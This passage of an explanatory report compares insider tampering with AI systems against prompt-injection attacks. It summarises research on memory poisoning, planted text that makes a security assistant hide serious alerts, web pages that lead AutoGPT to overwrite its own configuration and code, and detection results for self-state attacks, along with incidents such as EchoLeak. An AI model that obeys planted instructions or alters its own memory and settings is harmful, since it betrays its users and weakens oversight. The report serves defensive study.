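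FARMA suits an insider better than an outsider. It needs 13 entries in the agent's usual format, with labels chosen by the attacker. A person with access to the database could write them in minutes, whereas an outsider would have to get the agent to save each one correctly. In the experiment, the attacker can't read the agent's existing entries, watch it work or alter its system prompt. Many administrators could do all three, so the results may understate what they could achieve.

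For a public chatbot with separate memories, the realistic attacker is one who can only converse with it. For a company's internal assistant, an attacker with direct write access is realistic too, since dozens of employees may have that access. Neither study provides evidence on how many of them would misuse it.

### The two kinds of attack side by side

| | Tampering with write access | Prompt attacks |
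|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An authorised or stolen account, or control of a supplier; for public training data, only a web page | The ability to type to the model or write something it will read |
| People reached | Often everyone who uses the altered item, including a supplier's other customers | Usually one user, or everyone whose agent reads the same page |
| Persistence | Until somebody reverses the change; for poisoned weights, until somebody replaces the model | Usually one session; longer if the agent saves the text or changes a file |
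| Traces left | A changed item and, if logging works, the account that changed it | The text, if the company keeps it; often no break-in and no changed file |
| Main defences | Least privilege, second approvers, signatures, protected logs | Filters, limits on the agent's tools, isolation of untrusted text, human approval |
| Real incidents | Prompt edits at xAI, sabotage at ByteDance, altered software releases | False memories in ChatGPT, access to private code repositories, flaws in assistants that read email |

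The difference in traces affects what a security test will find. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert so that no analyst sees it. The attacker hasn't stolen a password, exploited a server or modified a database. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, could therefore find the infrastructure sound even though the assistant has failed at its main task.

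Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that a feasible attack should count as a penetration whenever it makes the AI's behaviour violate the system's purpose. They want testers to report how often an attack works, since a model may follow planted text on one occasion and ignore it on the next. They don't think this replaces ordinary security testing, and they write that the compromise of computing resources will remain the most important route of attack in many systems.

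The main defences against insider threats and prompt attacks only partly overlap. One defence against prompt attacks divides an agent into a planner, which decides what tools to use, and a separate part that reads untrusted text but can't choose the tools. At the insurer, the planner would decide to look up the policy and draft a letter before anything in the customer's letter could influence that decision. An administrator who edits the planner's instructions bypasses this defence completely, because the planner is supposed to trust those instructions. Conversely, signing the model file doesn't protect against a deceptive letter from a customer.

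Chu gives a general version of this argument, a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition, since no part of the attack reaches the layer that the control monitors. But real attacks often cross layers, so several controls can have a chance to detect them. Limiting what an agent may do also helps against both kinds of attack. If the insurer's assistant can draft a payment but not send it, neither a deceptive letter nor an altered guidance note can move money by itself.

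Some agents in use still lack much of this protection. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for browsing the web, and found that none tracked how untrusted text influenced the agent's decisions. The coding agents relied heavily on asking the user to approve risky actions, and Kim and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people until they approve without reading.

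### When a prompt attack changes stored files

An agent that can write files can turn a prompt attack into an insider attack, although the table treats the two as separate. Kim and colleagues studied five reported flaws in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. Two of them let text on a web page lead the agent to overwrite files that controlled it. One involved the settings for its container (the isolated environment it ran in), and the other involved parts of its source code. AutoGPT would use the altered files the next time it started. An outsider who controlled only a web page could therefore have made a change that normally requires a programmer's access.

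AutoGPT's developers made the container settings read-only and restricted where the agent could write. These fixes prevented the known damage but didn't stop a web page from steering the model. A third flaw weakened human approval, because hidden characters in a page could change what the operator saw on screen.

The confused deputy problem, as security engineers call it, arises when somebody who lacks authority gets a program to use its legitimate authority for them. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, examine a version they call a self-state attack, in which the agent damages its own memory, instructions or settings. The agents they studied run on the user's own computer and keep these items in ordinary files, some of which the agents must be able to change to do their work.

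Every change to a file has to go through the operating system, which makes it an attractive place for a defence. The difficulty is what the operating system knows about the change. Let π(*x*) be the information a security rule receives about an operation *x*, such as the account, the file and the type of change. If a malicious change *a* and a legitimate change *ℓ* satisfy

π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*)

then the rule has to allow both or block both. Suppose the insurer's agent adds a line to its memory saying that a handler likes short letters, and later adds one saying that a certain repair firm needs no inspection. The account, the file and the type of change are the same, and the lines could even have the same length. Only their meaning differs. The argument doesn't rule out a defence with more information, such as what task the agent is working on.

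Chen, Denis and colleagues tested existing defences on a simplified agent modelled on OpenClaw, running on Linux. In 35 of the 55 attacks they recorded, planted text led the agent to make a lasting change to its files. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly through the agent's account. The study therefore measures how well defences work once an attacker controls the agent's decisions, not how often attackers gain that control.

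The prevention tests covered six ways of altering the agent's main memory file. Making the file read-only stopped three of them, and transferring ownership to the administrator account stopped a fourth. The agent could still delete or replace the file, because on Linux this depends on the permissions of the folder that contains it. Three stricter controls stopped all six methods but also blocked an approved update to the same file, so an agent under those controls couldn't save anything new there.

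Detection involved a similar choice. The table shows five of the nine detection methods tested, with false alarms measured on 60 runs without an attack.

| Method | Attacks it could assess | Attacks caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after a run | 55 | 52 | 32 |
| Falco, which applies rules about suspicious activity | 55 | 43 | 21 |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system operations | 55 | 55 | 58 |
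| A statistical model of the size and timing of writes | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| CART, a decision tree | 23 | 15 | 3 |

The agent legitimately changed its own files in 32 of the clean runs, and AIDE flagged every one. AIDE was good at detecting changes but couldn't distinguish attacks from legitimate changes. CART raised the fewest false alarms of these five, but it could assess fewer than half of the 55 attacks and detected 15 of the 55 (27%). The clean runs came from only 20 different scenarios, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

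Logs were accurate but did little to help investigators recognise an attack. The researchers compared 21 attacks with matching clean runs, and in every attack and every clean run the operating system could identify the altered file and trace the change to the agent. Tracing a change to a human insider's account gives investigators somebody to question, but here the account belongs to the agent, and the person behind the change may be the unknown author of a web page.

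Backups worked best. Copies stored where the agent couldn't write survived an attack that also tried to destroy the backups, while copies under the agent's own account did not. In a further test, protected copies restored the files correctly after all eight types of corruption. But somebody still has to know when the corruption began, because a copy made after that point contains the false entry and one made too early is missing legitimate memories.

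Chen, Denis and colleagues suggest making each update to these files a separate decision, for example by sending it through a trusted program or allowing updates only at set times. This would stop a web page from changing memory during an unrelated task. The content of updates would still need to be judged, however, and memory filters have done poorly when a false entry reads like an ordinary fact. A person could realistically approve every update to settings and standing instructions, since these should change rarely.

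### What the incident record can show

Kim and colleagues cite several prompt-attack incidents. Attackers have used planted instructions to get into private repositories on GitHub, and have exploited web agents to reach people's bank accounts. Through a flaw called EchoLeak, a malicious document in a company email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send sensitive data to an attacker's server without the user doing anything. Researchers demonstrated some of these vulnerabilities, which shows that the attacks are possible but not that criminals use them.

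The record of write-access misuse is smaller but includes more real changes. Somebody altered Grok's instructions without permission, a ByteDance intern interfered with training jobs, and intruders released altered versions of Amazon Q and LiteLLM. Only the Grok and ByteDance cases involved insiders, and there is no public evidence that whoever edited Grok's instructions did it for money.

The number of cases in these two records isn't comparable, because cases reach the public in different ways. Anyone can test a public chatbot and get credit for publishing the result, but a researcher can't normally take a job at a bank and tamper with its assistant. Companies also have reasons to deal with a dishonest employee quietly, and outsiders are unlikely to notice a change in a private assistant.

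Suppose the public learns of half of all prompt attacks but only one insider case in 20. Then 20 published prompt attacks would represent 40 real ones, and two published insider cases would also represent 40. Nobody knows the true rates, and prompt attacks may sometimes be less likely than insider cases to become public. For example, a person whose agent leaks a password after reading a web page may never find out how somebody broke into their account.

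Academic surveys can't fill this gap. Many real cases first appear in vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, which Chu's survey of 116 papers largely leaves out. Slow attacks are also harder to study. As of April 2026, when the survey's search ended, Chu had found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions or lying dormant in a model.

Insider cases sometimes become public through the courts, as an alleged one at OpenAI did in October 2026. Federal prosecutors charged an engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team searching for surveillance equipment found a hidden recorder in a conference room on 30 September. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports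 that, according to the complaint, the recorder was in a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At a hearing the following week, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The defence lawyer said that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory". The judge ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. His trial is due to begin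 on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

The case concerns confidentiality. Nobody has accused the engineer of altering a model, a prompt or training data, so it would not count as a tampering incident even if prosecutors proved the charge. But it involves a kind of access that the published classes of attacker leave out, since an employee can enter a meeting room without any special permission on the company's computers.
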